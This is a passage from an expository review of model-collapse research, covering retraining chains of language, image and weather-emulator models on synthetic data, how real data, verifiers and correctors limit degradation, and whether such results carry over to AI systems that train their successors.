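Later models generated a larger share of passages that were very probable under the original model, as one would expect from the loss of rare events. But they also generated some passages that the original would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues attribute such errors to limits of the network and its training method, which add to the effects of small samples.

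Using beam search to generate the text probably made the narrowing worse. This method compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, so it favours common phrases, much as a low temperature does. But every generation continued passages of real text, which kept the chain partly tied to real data.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image generators in three kinds of loop:

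- In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on generated images.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model trains on generated images and the same fixed set of real ones.
- In the fresh data loop, each model trains on generated images and a new set of real ones.

They concluded that, without enough fresh real data in each generation, the quality or variety of the images declines. The decline was noticeable within a few generations. In some training loops, they also sampled in a way that improved quality but reduced variety.

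In both studies, the synthetic data in the training set usually came from only the latest model, even when the set still included real data.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the internet accumulate instead of being replaced. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. They trained each new model from scratch, either on the previous model's stories alone or on the original stories plus those of every earlier model.

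The error on original stories not used in training rose with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. This held for every model size and both sampling temperatures, although replacement was more damaging at the lower temperature.

Accumulation also gave later models more training data, so the team ran a control in which the dataset grew by the same amount but contained only the latest model's stories. The error still rose, though more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore helped beyond the effect of having more data.

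The reason is easiest to follow for a model that estimates a single number. Suppose the first model's estimate has a random error e₁ from its limited data. It generates a second dataset centred on that estimate, with a new random error e₂. If the second model sees only the new data, its error is e₁ + e₂. If it sees both datasets, it averages them:

½ × e₁ + ½ × (e₁ + e₂) = e₁ + e₂/2

The third model's new error counts for only a third, and so on. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same pattern for linear regression with d inputs, noise variance σ² and T examples per generation:

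replacing: squared error of model n = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: squared error of model n = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The formula for replacement comes from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. The sum in the other formula never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). For the control, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit. The table gives each squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

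| Generation | Replacing | Growing, all synthetic | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulation limits the damage, but in this calculation every later model is still worse than the first. All the synthetic data contains the error e₁, and no later generation can detect it. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls this outcome "mitigation" and uses "prevention" only for chains in which later models at least match the first. According to the paper, every method previously shown to achieve prevention used outside information, such as a verifier or fresh real data.

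The regression also assumes that the fitting method is unbiased. Suppose instead that every fit adds the same systematic error b, for instance because the network always smooths storms a little. With replacement, the error after n generations is n × b. With accumulation, the second model trains on one dataset with no such error and one with error b, then adds b of its own, which makes 1.5b. Continuing in this way gives

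b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This reaches 2.9b after ten generations and 5.2b after a hundred, and has no upper limit. Accumulation therefore controls random errors better than systematic ones.

That may explain a less favourable result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues. They also trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and rebuild them, on photographs of faces. The error rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. They mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

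### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a single round of training. They find that when a dataset mixes real and synthetic data in fixed proportions, even 1 per cent synthetic data can stop the model from improving as the dataset grows.

A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose that in the real data the output rises by 1.0 for each unit of input, while in the synthetic data it rises by 1.2. A regression on the mixture learns a slope in between, in proportion to the synthetic share. Adding more of the same mixture makes the model more certain of that slope but doesn't bring it closer to 1.0. In the general case, the extra squared error is approximately

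(synthetic share)² × (size of the mismatch)²

The last column of this table gives the number of examples at which the remaining error equals the random error from limited data, assuming the inputs and the noise both have a variance of 1.

| Synthetic share | Slope learned | Squared error that remains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.002 | 0.000004 | 250,000 |
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
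| 50% | 1.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 0.04 | 25 |

So 1 per cent synthetic data does limit how far the error can fall, but the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of the error from purely synthetic data. A developer may never have enough data to reach that limit. With less data, biased synthetic data can still be useful, as the simulated Pacific winters were in the previous section. The web-text mixtures that Kang and colleagues tested may also have been too small to reach their limit.

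The limit exists because the synthetic data have consistent errors. If the errors were purely random, the mismatch would be zero and more data would continue to help. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that giving synthetic data less weight doesn't remove the limit unless the weight is almost zero. In their theory, larger models usually degrade more, although very large ones can become more robust again. They report supporting experiments with GPT-2 models trained on children's stories generated by another language model.

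An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Tale of Tails* (2024), looks at synthetic data that lacks rare cases. It describes collapse as a change in the scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the size of the model or its dataset. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' summary, adding more of this synthetic data can't restore the improvement that real data would give, but mixing in enough real data can.

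### One chain, several verdicts

These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define "collapse" differently. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, accumulation keeps the squared error below 1.64 times the first model's, which they don't count as collapse. But the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first. If all of that data were real, its squared error would be about a hundredth of the first model's. With accumulation, the error is roughly 160 times that, which counts as collapse by Dohmatob and colleagues' definition.

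Rylan Schaeffer, one of the researchers on the accumulation study, surveyed the competing definitions of collapse with colleagues in 2025. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws on that survey to explain that the kind of collapse a study reports depends on what it measures. It also cites the survey's argument that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, which fits the calculation for a million readings.

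Shi and colleagues found that models also start to copy their training data, a faster change that mostly doesn't show up in the variance. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, then trained each new model only on its predecessor's images. They measured the distance from each generated image to the nearest image in that model's training data. This distance fell almost exponentially over the generations, until the models could only copy.

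The generated images formed many tight clusters while their overall range stayed fairly stable, so their variance was a poor warning sign. Starting with more real images delayed the change. The six starting sets ranged from 1,024 to 32,768 images, and the models trained on the smallest set were copying from the first generation onwards.

| Study | What it counts as collapse | What happens to earlier data |
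|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Loss of rare events, then of most variety | Dropped, or a tenth of the original kept |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Falling quality or variety | Depends on the loop |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error that keeps growing | Dropped in one version, all kept in the other |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | More data no longer helps | Only one round, with a fixed real share |
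| Shi and colleagues | Copying instead of generating new images | Dropped in the main experiments |

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extend the analysis to groups of models that learn from one another. They count a model as collapsed when its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. In their theory, the outcome depends on who learns from whom. One of their examples has six members:

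- A and B are stable sources, which never change.
- C learns from A and B, and F learns only from C.
- D trains only on its own output.
- E learns from both B and D.

C and F stay accurate, although F never trains directly on a stable source. D collapses. E also collapses, because D's growing errors keep entering E's training data. Access to good data is therefore not enough to prevent collapse if a model also keeps learning from a source that no longer receives good data.

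In this theory, a model that no longer changes counts as stable, just as real data does, because its errors stay fixed. This is why ordinary distillation from a finished teacher doesn't cause collapse, even if every training example is synthetic. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical fitting methods. They assume that every model starts with data from the real distribution, and they don't cover a chain that begins with a badly biased teacher.

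Some recent accounts still leave these conditions out. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally considered irreversible. A collapsed model's output no longer contains what the chain has lost, but a developer who has kept the original data can train a new model on it.

### Turbulence with the wrong extremes

*Static and Dynamic Diffusion Emulators* (2025), a study of simulated turbulence, comes closest to testing repeated training in a weather emulator. Researchers have few examples of the most extreme weather, so they would like emulators to generate more. The study tested this on two-dimensional flows that resemble large-scale motion in the atmosphere. One emulator generated separate snapshots of the flow from random noise, and another moved the flow forward in time.

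Both emulators produced extreme events stronger than any in their training data, but neither got the frequency of such events right. Frequency matters when designing a flood barrier, because the required height depends on the return period, the average time between floods of a given size. If an emulator generated plausible giant storms but made them ten times too common, designers who relied on it would build the barrier too high.

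The researchers then tried to make up for the small training set by repeatedly adding the emulators' output to it and retraining. The samples and the estimates of extremes got steadily worse. The researchers conclude that diffusion models trained only on data cannot learn the underlying process from a small training set.

Adding data instead of replacing it didn't protect these emulators, and the calculation with a systematic error b suggests one reason. An emulator trained on a small dataset probably makes the same kinds of error each time, and its output contains nothing to correct them. The image model that deteriorated despite accumulation had also started with little data.

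Emulators trained only once have sometimes done better with rare events:

- Lancelin (2026) reports that emulators trained on 100 years of climate simulation produced events with return periods far longer than that. The events developed in a realistic way. Their exact frequencies were affected by the emulators' biases, but even simple corrections made them more accurate than estimates from extreme value theory, the standard statistical method.
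- *AI Emulation of Stochastic Sudden Stratospheric Warming with Interpretable Latent Structure* (2026) emulated a simple model of the winds high above the pole, which occasionally break down. An emulator trained on only 33 breakdowns matched the long-term statistics as well as one trained on 388.

The second system is much simpler than two-dimensional turbulence, which may be why so few examples were enough. To improve the training data, the developers removed some samples from a state that the emulator produced too often. They could identify that state because they had the original model to compare against.

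Retraining can also help if the new examples come from outside the emulator. Hassanzadeh's *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* reports that a few examples of very rare events from a physics-based model can be enough to teach an emulator to forecast such events. These examples contained information the emulator could not have generated itself.

### What the successful students had

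The next table compares two of the earlier successes with two of the chains that collapsed.

| | Teacher's error | Selection | New information | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number student of a crude solver | Systematic, but hard for the student to copy | Only waves of one length | None from data | 1 |
| Chess models | Mostly random, differing between players | The most common moves | Games by many players | 1 |
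| OPT-125m | Each model's own errors | The most probable text | None, or a tenth of the original data | 9 |
| Turbulence emulators | Probably the same errors each time | None reported | None after the first training set | Several |

The two-number student benefited from having a different design from its teacher. In a chain, teacher and student usually have the same design, so this advantage disappears after the first step at the latest.

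The chess models could average over many players whose blunders differed. A second-generation model trained on games played by one of them would have only one player to learn from. The first model's games would contain fewer blunders, but they would include no other players' moves to correct its consistent errors. Choosing the most common move again would therefore reinforce those errors.

Selection can help or harm a chain of models, and it helps only if it favours something related to what the final test measures. Chess players benefit from choosing common moves because common moves tend to be good. In the OPT experiment, beam search chose common text, but being common doesn't make text more accurate or useful, and the test measured how well the models predicted the full variety of Wikipedia.

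The number of generations matters less by itself. A chain that lost 1 per cent of its variety each round would barely change after two or three, while the model trained on Shi and colleagues' smallest training set produced copies in the first round. Long-range distillation used one generation, a fixed teacher and further training on ERA5, so its success neither contradicts the collapse of the turbulence emulators nor shows that a tenth generation would work.

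### Why drift in a rollout is different

An emulator can also go wrong during a rollout, without retraining. *Thermalizer* (Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna, 2025) explains that small errors can carry an emulator into states unlike its training data, where it makes larger errors.

Whether this happens depends on whether the learned rule corrects departures from normal. Suppose an emulator makes the air 0.1 degrees too warm at every step, but warm air also loses 10 per cent of its excess heat per step. The excess e then follows

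e(next) = 0.9 × e(now) + 0.1

The error settles at 1 degree, however long the rollout lasts. If the rule instead amplified departures by even 1 per cent per step, the error would grow without limit. ACE's stability over 100 simulated years suggests that its rule mostly pulls the atmosphere back towards a normal state.

Training on one-step forecasts doesn't guarantee such a rule. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) compared diffusion emulators of different sizes. One with 500,000 weights had the lowest error on held-out data, but its rollouts were unstable. All the models belonged to a single generation, so training on synthetic data did not cause the instability.

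When each emulator is trained only on the previous one's output, the normal state can drift over generations, even if each rollout is stable. Suppose the first emulator's output is 1 degree too warm. A second emulator trained on it learns to pull the air back towards that warmer climate. If it also has the same fault as the first, it settles at 2 degrees too warm, and a third would settle at 3.

The remedies differ too. Pedersen and colleagues reduced drift by removing noise from the emulator's output during the rollout, using a diffusion model that had learned what normal states look like. This kept forecasts of turbulent and chaotic systems stable for about a hundred times longer, without changing the emulator's weights. In a chain of generations, this only works if the diffusion model has learned from the original system. If the developers also retrained it on each emulator's output, it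 would treat the latest drift as normal.

The two processes combine when developers use rollouts as training data. Martin and colleagues discarded the DLESyM runs that became unstable, but their student models learned any slower drift in the remaining runs.

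## How much outside correction repeated training needs

A chain of models rarely removes inherited errors by itself, so something outside the chain has to correct them. This grounding can take several forms:

- Developers can mix real data into every generation's training set. An emulator might train partly on its predecessor's output and partly on ERA5.
- They can test the model's outputs with a verifier and train only on those that pass. The training data are still synthetic, but the model doesn't decide which outputs to keep.
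- They can find out where the model is wrong and take new measurements there, for example by adding rain gauges in a region where an emulator forecasts rain badly.

The percentage of real data in a training set does not measure how much that data corrects the model. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a proof checker can reject invalid proofs even if a model wrote all of them. But a large collection of real data may correct very little if it only repeats what the model has already learned.

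### How small corrections add up

Zenil and colleagues start with a simple model of mixing. Let P be the true distribution, meaning how often each possible output occurs in reality, and let Q be the current model's version of it. If real data make up a share a of the next training set, then

next Q = a × P + (1 − a) × Q

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each generation multiplies the error by 1 − a. After n generations, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

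(1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

The table compares three schedules for the share of real data.

| Real share in successive generations | Error left after 10 | After 50 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 8% | almost none |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 51% | 50% |

In the second row, the share of real data falls towards zero, but so does the error. The error is multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, which leaves 1/(n + 1) of it after n generations. This is equivalent to starting with one flawed batch of data and adding an equally large batch of correct data each generation, so that after 50 generations the flawed batch is one of 51.

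In the third row, the shares of real data shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than about 0.64, and half of the initial error remains. When every generation uses some synthetic data, the error disappears only if the sum of the shares grows without limit. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the share of real data doesn't have to stay above any fixed minimum.

This calculation assumes that developers can sample directly from the truth. If they mix in ERA5 instead, the chain moves towards ERA5, including its excess drizzle. The calculation also assumes that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, so the only error is the one present at the start.

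### When every generation adds new errors

Real training adds random errors because each dataset is finite. Suppose every generation uses the same number of examples and the same real share a. The squared error then settles at about

(squared error from one generation's sampling) / (1 − (1 − a)²)

If half the data in every generation is real, the limit on random error is 1.3 times the error from a single generation. The limit rises to about 10 times with 5 per cent real data and about 50 times with 1 per cent. A small constant share of real data therefore keeps random error from growing indefinitely, but the limit may be too high to be useful.

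Shrinking the share of real data on the schedule 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fails if the datasets stay the same size, because random errors build up faster than the real data remove them. Zenil and colleagues prove that the error still goes to zero, even as the share of real data does too, if the number of real examples per generation grows without limit.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose to avoid such growth by using a neural network to select synthetic examples that pull each estimate back towards a reference. They say this works with datasets of constant size, but their proof assumes that the random error added in each round shrinks to zero, which wouldn't normally happen unless the datasets grew. The filter also needs outside correction, because it learns from examples that a person or machine has labelled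 as good.

Systematic errors are harder to control. Suppose an emulator chain starts out correct, but each round of training makes the simulated air 0.1 degrees warmer. Without real data, the error reaches 5 degrees after 50 generations. With a constant 5 per cent of real data, it is about 1.8 degrees after 50 generations and eventually settles at 0.1/0.05 = 2 degrees. The schedule of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on removed an old error almost completely, but here the error is 2.6 degrees after 50 generations and keeps rising, because the shrinking share of real data can't offset the warming added in each round.

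### Thresholds for real data

In 2023, researchers proved that a chain can stay stable without any fresh real data. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied chains that fine-tune each model on the same fixed set of real data plus synthetic data from the previous model. Let λ be the number of synthetic examples per real one. Their theorem guarantees stability if

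λ × (1 + x) < 1/2

Here x measures how badly the best model of the chosen design fits the real data, scaled by how sensitive training is to the mismatch. If the design can fit the data perfectly, x = 0, and the training set can include up to one synthetic example for every two real ones, making it at most a third synthetic.

The guarantee also requires the first model to be close to the best possible one. With limited data, the theory shows only that later models probably stay near the best one, at a distance that depends on sampling and training errors. Bertrand and colleagues stress that their condition is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary.

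A year later, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit of one third. Its condition is λ < 1/(2x), with x below 1, assuming unlimited samples and, again, a good starting model.

| Mismatch x | Highest synthetic share, 2023 theorem | Highest synthetic share, 2024 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | any share below 100% |
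| 0.1 | 31% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |

When x is 0 in the newer theorem, each generation keeps a fraction of the error equal to the synthetic share, as in the mixing model above. The old limit of one third came from the method of proof and does not mark where models start to collapse.

Bertrand and colleagues also found that the share of real data needed for stable retraining varied. They retrained image generators on CIFAR-10 photographs and on a collection of faces. A diffusion model called EDM stayed stable on the CIFAR-10 photographs even with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. On faces, the same kind of model was stable only with fewer than one synthetic image for every two real ones. With equal numbers, its faces still looked about as good as those from a model retrained only on real images, although their measured quality could get worse. Every model retrained only on its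 own output deteriorated.

These results seem to contradict Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that image generators needed fresh real data. One difference is that they trained each model from scratch, while Bertrand and colleagues continued training the previous one. The theorem also covers only chains that start close to the best model, so it doesn't rule out collapse after a poor start.

In another proof, from *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), stability depends on the model's architecture as well as the share of real data. For transformers that learn from examples in their prompt, the paper shows that a constant share of real data is enough for convergence.

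### Keeping rare outcomes

A chain can look stable on average while it loses rare events. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, relate the amount of human data to the probability of the rarest outcome. In their setup, every round adds new human data and new synthetic data to a growing dataset. Let μ be the number of human examples per synthetic one, δ the true probability of the rarest outcome, and η the largest error that training can introduce in any outcome's probability. If μδ is larger than η, then in the long run the model gives every outcome a probability of at least about

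(μδ − η) / (1 + μ)

Suppose the rarest outcome has a true probability of 1 per cent and training errors can reach 0.2 percentage points. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, the model's probability for that outcome is guaranteed to stay above about 0.4 per cent. With one human example for every ten synthetic ones, μδ (the ratio of human to synthetic data times the outcome's true probability) is only 0.1 per cent. This is smaller than the possible training error, so the guarantee no longer holds. For an outcome ten times rarer, the guarantee would require more than two human examples for every synthetic one.

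Marchi and colleagues' main theorem also guarantees that the whole distribution stays close to its long-run target, but it needs far more human data. At a sampling temperature of 1, it requires more than 200 human examples per synthetic one if the rarest outcome has a probability of 10 per cent, and about two trillion if that probability is one in a million. They prove only that these amounts are sufficient, although they describe them as the minimum required. In their equation, at a temperature of 1 and with no training error, any positive amount of human data works.

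### How many mistakes a verifier can make

A verifier can make a chain improve without adding any real examples to the training set. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how accurate it has to be when a model labels examples with one of two answers. Let p be the fraction of labels that are wrong. The verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the student learns the right rule if

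p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This is the condition for correct labels to outnumber wrong ones after filtering. The table shows what happens to 1,000 labels if 80 per cent of them are wrong.

| Verifier | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Highest error rate it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 50% |
| Keeps 90% of correct and 30% of wrong | 180 | 240 | 75% |
| Keeps 90% of correct and 10% of wrong | 180 | 80 | 90% |

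Only the last verifier is good enough. One that kept 9 per cent of correct labels and 1 per cent of wrong ones would work equally well in theory, but the developers would have to generate ten times as many labels. Like a majority vote, a verifier can miss shared mistakes. If it always accepts one misconception, the student will learn it, even if the verifier's average accuracy is high.

In smaller simulations, a weak verifier worked best with about 10,000 selected examples and did worse with more. Extra data reduced random error but also trained the student model to repeat the verifier's consistent mistakes.

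Feng and colleagues then tested a transformer that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. After training on 200,000 correct examples, it came within 1 per cent of the right answer on 20 per cent of new problems. When it generated 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was that accurate for 60 per cent of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19 per cent. Selecting the accurate candidates therefore required outside help.

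A new transformer trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that wrote them. When an exact verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The team also weakened the verifier so that it let through some wrong answers at random. By the formula above, new transformers began to beat the original model once the verifier let through fewer than about 54 per cent of wrong answers. At that threshold, only about a third of the training answers were correct.

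Feng and colleagues say this is close to what their theory predicts, but the theory would require a verifier that lets through only about 25 per cent. The likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, so correct answers can be the most common without being a majority.

Choosing a verifier is harder when no exact test exists. The team had a Llama-2 model write news summaries, then selected some of them to train another copy. Selecting the summaries closest to ones written by people gave the best results, but this requires a human summary of every article. Selecting with a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries than Llama-2, worked no better than selecting at random. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries. It may have favoured examples that were easy to learn, and the selection also drew on articles absent from its original training data. All these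 experiments cover one round of retraining, so they don't show how a verifier's mistakes would build up over many rounds.

### Weak help and a strict checker

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, studied many rounds and asked how weak the outside help can be. Their method works like this:

1. The current model writes several answers to every training question, and a checker keeps the correct ones.
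2. An outside source, such as a group of people, answers the questions on which the model failed. At least a fraction β of these answers must be correct, but nobody has to say which.
3. The next model trains on the answers from both steps, along with the data from earlier rounds.

The argument comes from boosting, a method that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones, each focused on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Here it is applied to a strong learner trained on weak data. When the outside source gets a question right, the next model has some chance of giving the same answer. With enough attempts, the model will give that answer and the checker will recognise it as correct. Correct answers to that question then enter the training data in every later round and eventually outweigh the wrong ones.

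The set of unsolved questions therefore shrinks by at least a fraction β each round. If 10 per cent of the outside answers are correct, about 35 per cent of questions remain unsolved after 10 rounds and 4 per cent after 30. The theorem gives the number of rounds after which the model is very likely to reach an overall error of ε:

rounds = (ln(2/ε) + 2) / β + 1

This version gives the outside answers a total weight of ε in each round's new data. To reach an error of 5 per cent on 7,000 questions, the theorem requires 58 rounds and about 170 attempts per question if the outside answers are correct 10 per cent of the time. If they are correct 1 per cent of the time, it requires 570 rounds and about 2,150 attempts per question. Less accurate outside answers slow training but don't lower the accuracy the model can finally reach.

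This result assumes that the checker never makes a mistake and that the learner reproduces its training data exactly. The outside source also has to keep answering a fraction β of the remaining questions correctly, even though these get harder as the model solves the easy ones. Amin and colleagues suggest that people could do this by correcting the improved model's nearly right answers. The theorem covers only the training questions, so it doesn't guarantee better answers to new ones.

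They tested the method with Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights, on the GSM8K arithmetic problems and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved. Every method except the last used five rounds of training.

| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| All of the model's answers | 15.3 | 19.4 |
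| Its correct answers | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Its correct answers, plus extra answers to random questions | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Its correct answers, plus extra answers to questions it failed | 44.6 | 32.8 |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 |

The extra answers came from the original Gemma model, not from people or a stronger model. The model made a fixed number of attempts each round, and the team used the correct ones, if there were any. So the checker selected the outside answers too, which the theory doesn't require. In another version, half of the extra answers were wrong, and the GSM8K score was still 43.8.

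Filtering out wrong answers explains most of the improvement. The model trained on its own unchecked answers became worse, while the one trained on only its correct answers matched the model trained on human solutions. Concentrating the extra attempts on questions the model had failed added 2.6 points on GSM8K. On MBPP, this helped with the training tasks but not with new ones, perhaps because there were only 374 training tasks.

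### When people choose what they like

Many outputs can't be checked against a right answer, so people choose the ones they prefer. Ferbach and colleagues describe how users of the image generator Midjourney receive four pictures and pick one to enlarge. Some of the chosen pictures then enter datasets that later models may train on.

Repeated training on such choices alone provably increases the average score that users would give. But the scores become less varied, until the model produces only the highest-scoring kind of output. Suppose a model produces two styles of picture equally often, and users prefer the first in 62 per cent of direct comparisons. If users choose from a very large number of pictures each time, the first style makes up 99 per cent of the output after 10 rounds.

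In this theory, a strict pass-or-fail test narrows a model's outputs less than graded choices do. It removes the failures but keeps the original proportions among the outputs that pass, so a model with many ways to solve a problem can keep them all. In practice, some of that variety would still be lost by chance because samples are finite. Mixing in real data limits the narrowing caused by graded choices, and the average score still ends up higher than at the start.

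### A simulator that corrects the data

A verifier discards bad outputs, but a program can sometimes repair them instead. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, used a physics simulator to repair generated human movements. Their model generates a moving skeleton from a description such as "get down on all fours". Some of the movements are physically impossible, such as a foot passing through the floor.

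A control program inside the simulator tries to imitate each movement with a body that obeys the laws of physics. The imitation then replaces the original movement in the training data. This works more like data assimilation than filtering. Here the simulator only corrects the training data, whereas ACE's simulator supplied it.

Gillman and colleagues continued the chain for 50 generations and kept the real recordings in every training set. In the hardest test, they used only 64 real recordings and 64 synthetic ones. Without correction, the movements became less realistic and matched their descriptions poorly. The corrected model eventually did about as well as one trained for the same time on the real recordings alone. With 2,794 real recordings and a quarter as many synthetic ones, the uncorrected chain did less badly than in the smaller test, but correction still helped.

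The corrected data thus did little harm, though the comparison with real recordings doesn't show that they added much either. The simulator also can't check whether a movement matches its description. If the model generated a physically possible walk when asked for a crawl, the simulator wouldn't correct the mistake.

Gillman and colleagues' theory treats correction as a blend of the model's output with that of the best possible model. As the correction gets stronger, the number of synthetic examples the theory permits per real one rises from 1/2, the limit in the theorem by Bertrand and colleagues, to 1. Real correctors are less reliable than the best possible model, but they don't need complete knowledge of the truth. In a simpler test with handwritten digits, Gillman and colleagues replaced each generated image with the nearest of 16 typical images of that digit. This prevented the illegible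 digits that appeared without correction, even with three synthetic images for every two real ones.

### Why no single percentage is enough

Xie and Hu note that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, and the results above suggest why. A constant 5 per cent of real data eventually removes an error that was present only at the start, but not one that is added in every round. A verifier that accepts too many wrong answers can leave a chain worse off than a small amount of real data would. A share of real data large enough to keep common outcomes accurate may still contain almost no examples of a rare one.

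It also matters which real data the developers collect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emulator is accurate except in one kind of storm, which accounts for 1 in 1,000 weather states and which it always forecasts wrongly. Each new generation trains on 100,000 examples. One team replaces 20 per cent of them with randomly chosen real examples, about 20 of which show that storm. Another team replaces only 1 per cent, but chooses real examples of that storm, so it adds 1,000 of them.

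| | 20% real, random | 1% real, all storms |
|---|---|---|
| Real examples | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Real storms | 20 | 1,000 |
| Wrong synthetic storms | 80 | 99 |
| Storm error left after one generation | 80% | 9% |

The last row comes from applying the mixing model only to storms. The team with random data would need 11 generations and 220,000 real examples to do as well as the other team does in one generation.

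The 1,000 storms make this weather 11 times as common in the training data as in reality. That may not matter much for an emulator that only predicts the next state from the current one. But a model that generates weather from scratch would produce far too many storms unless the developers gave those examples less weight. The chosen storms also wouldn't help correct an emulator that was one degree too cold everywhere, though the random data would remove a fifth of that error in each generation.

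There is little direct evidence on how much such targeting helps. The test by Amin and colleagues showed a modest gain on one task and none on the other. Shi and colleagues mixed 32,768 old real images, 10,000 synthetic ones and 10,000 fresh real ones, then chose 40,000 for training. A selection method based on entropy gave better results than random selection. However, the method chose among existing images and didn't look for places where the model was wrong.

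Developers also have to find an error before they can collect data to correct it, and random checks help with this. If a model fails on 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. A few hundred random checks may therefore be worthwhile in each generation, even if most of the correction comes from examples chosen afterwards.

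## Does the weather case carry over to AI systems that build their successors?

The weather results suggest an argument about AI systems that train or design their successors:

1. Some emulators are more accurate than the simulators that produced their training data.
2. A language model trained on another model's output is a student in the same sense.
3. Developers can repeat the step and use each student as the next teacher.
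4. So successive AI systems can keep improving with little outside data.

None of the studies above makes the argument in this form, but they provide evidence on each premise. The third premise is the weakest, because most of the gains described so far happen only once.

### Students in the same sense

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Koehler and Thuerey's networks, although the solvers they beat were deliberately crude. GraphCast and ACE provide weaker evidence, because GraphCast was trained on data that had been corrected using observations, and ACE's scores mostly measure how closely it reproduces the simulator it was trained on.

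The second premise is true by definition. Anyone with a teacher, a student and a set of checked answers can calculate a superiority ratio, whether the outputs are temperatures or computer programs.

But language models usually learn in less favourable conditions. Koehler and Thuerey chose weak teachers with a known flaw, whereas developers normally distil from a stronger model to transfer its ability, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A successor also tends to have the same design as its predecessor, and may inherit traits that filtering doesn't remove.

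### Which tasks resemble forecasting

Four features of weather forecasting make it easier to tell whether a student has improved on its teacher. The laws of physics don't change, forecasters can check each forecast against observations within days, and errors can be measured numerically. The simulator is not a learned model, so it shares no training data with its student. AI tasks have these features to different degrees.

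| | Weather | Formal proofs | Code | Open-ended judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes, the laws of physics | Yes, axioms and rules of inference | Yes for the programming language, no for what users want | No |
| Outside check | Daily observations | Proof checker | Tests, which may miss faults | Slow or missing |
| Error as a number | Yes | No, a proof is valid or invalid | Partly: pass or fail, plus speed and memory use | Mostly ratings, which people dispute |
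| Teacher that isn't a learner | Yes, if it is a simulator | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

Formal mathematics has better checks than weather in one respect. A proof checker covers every step of a proof, while large parts of the Southern Ocean have few instruments to check forecasts against.

But proof checkers and program tests give less detail than a thermometer. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, a pass-or-fail result gives only about 0.08 bits of information per attempt on average. A proof checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving.

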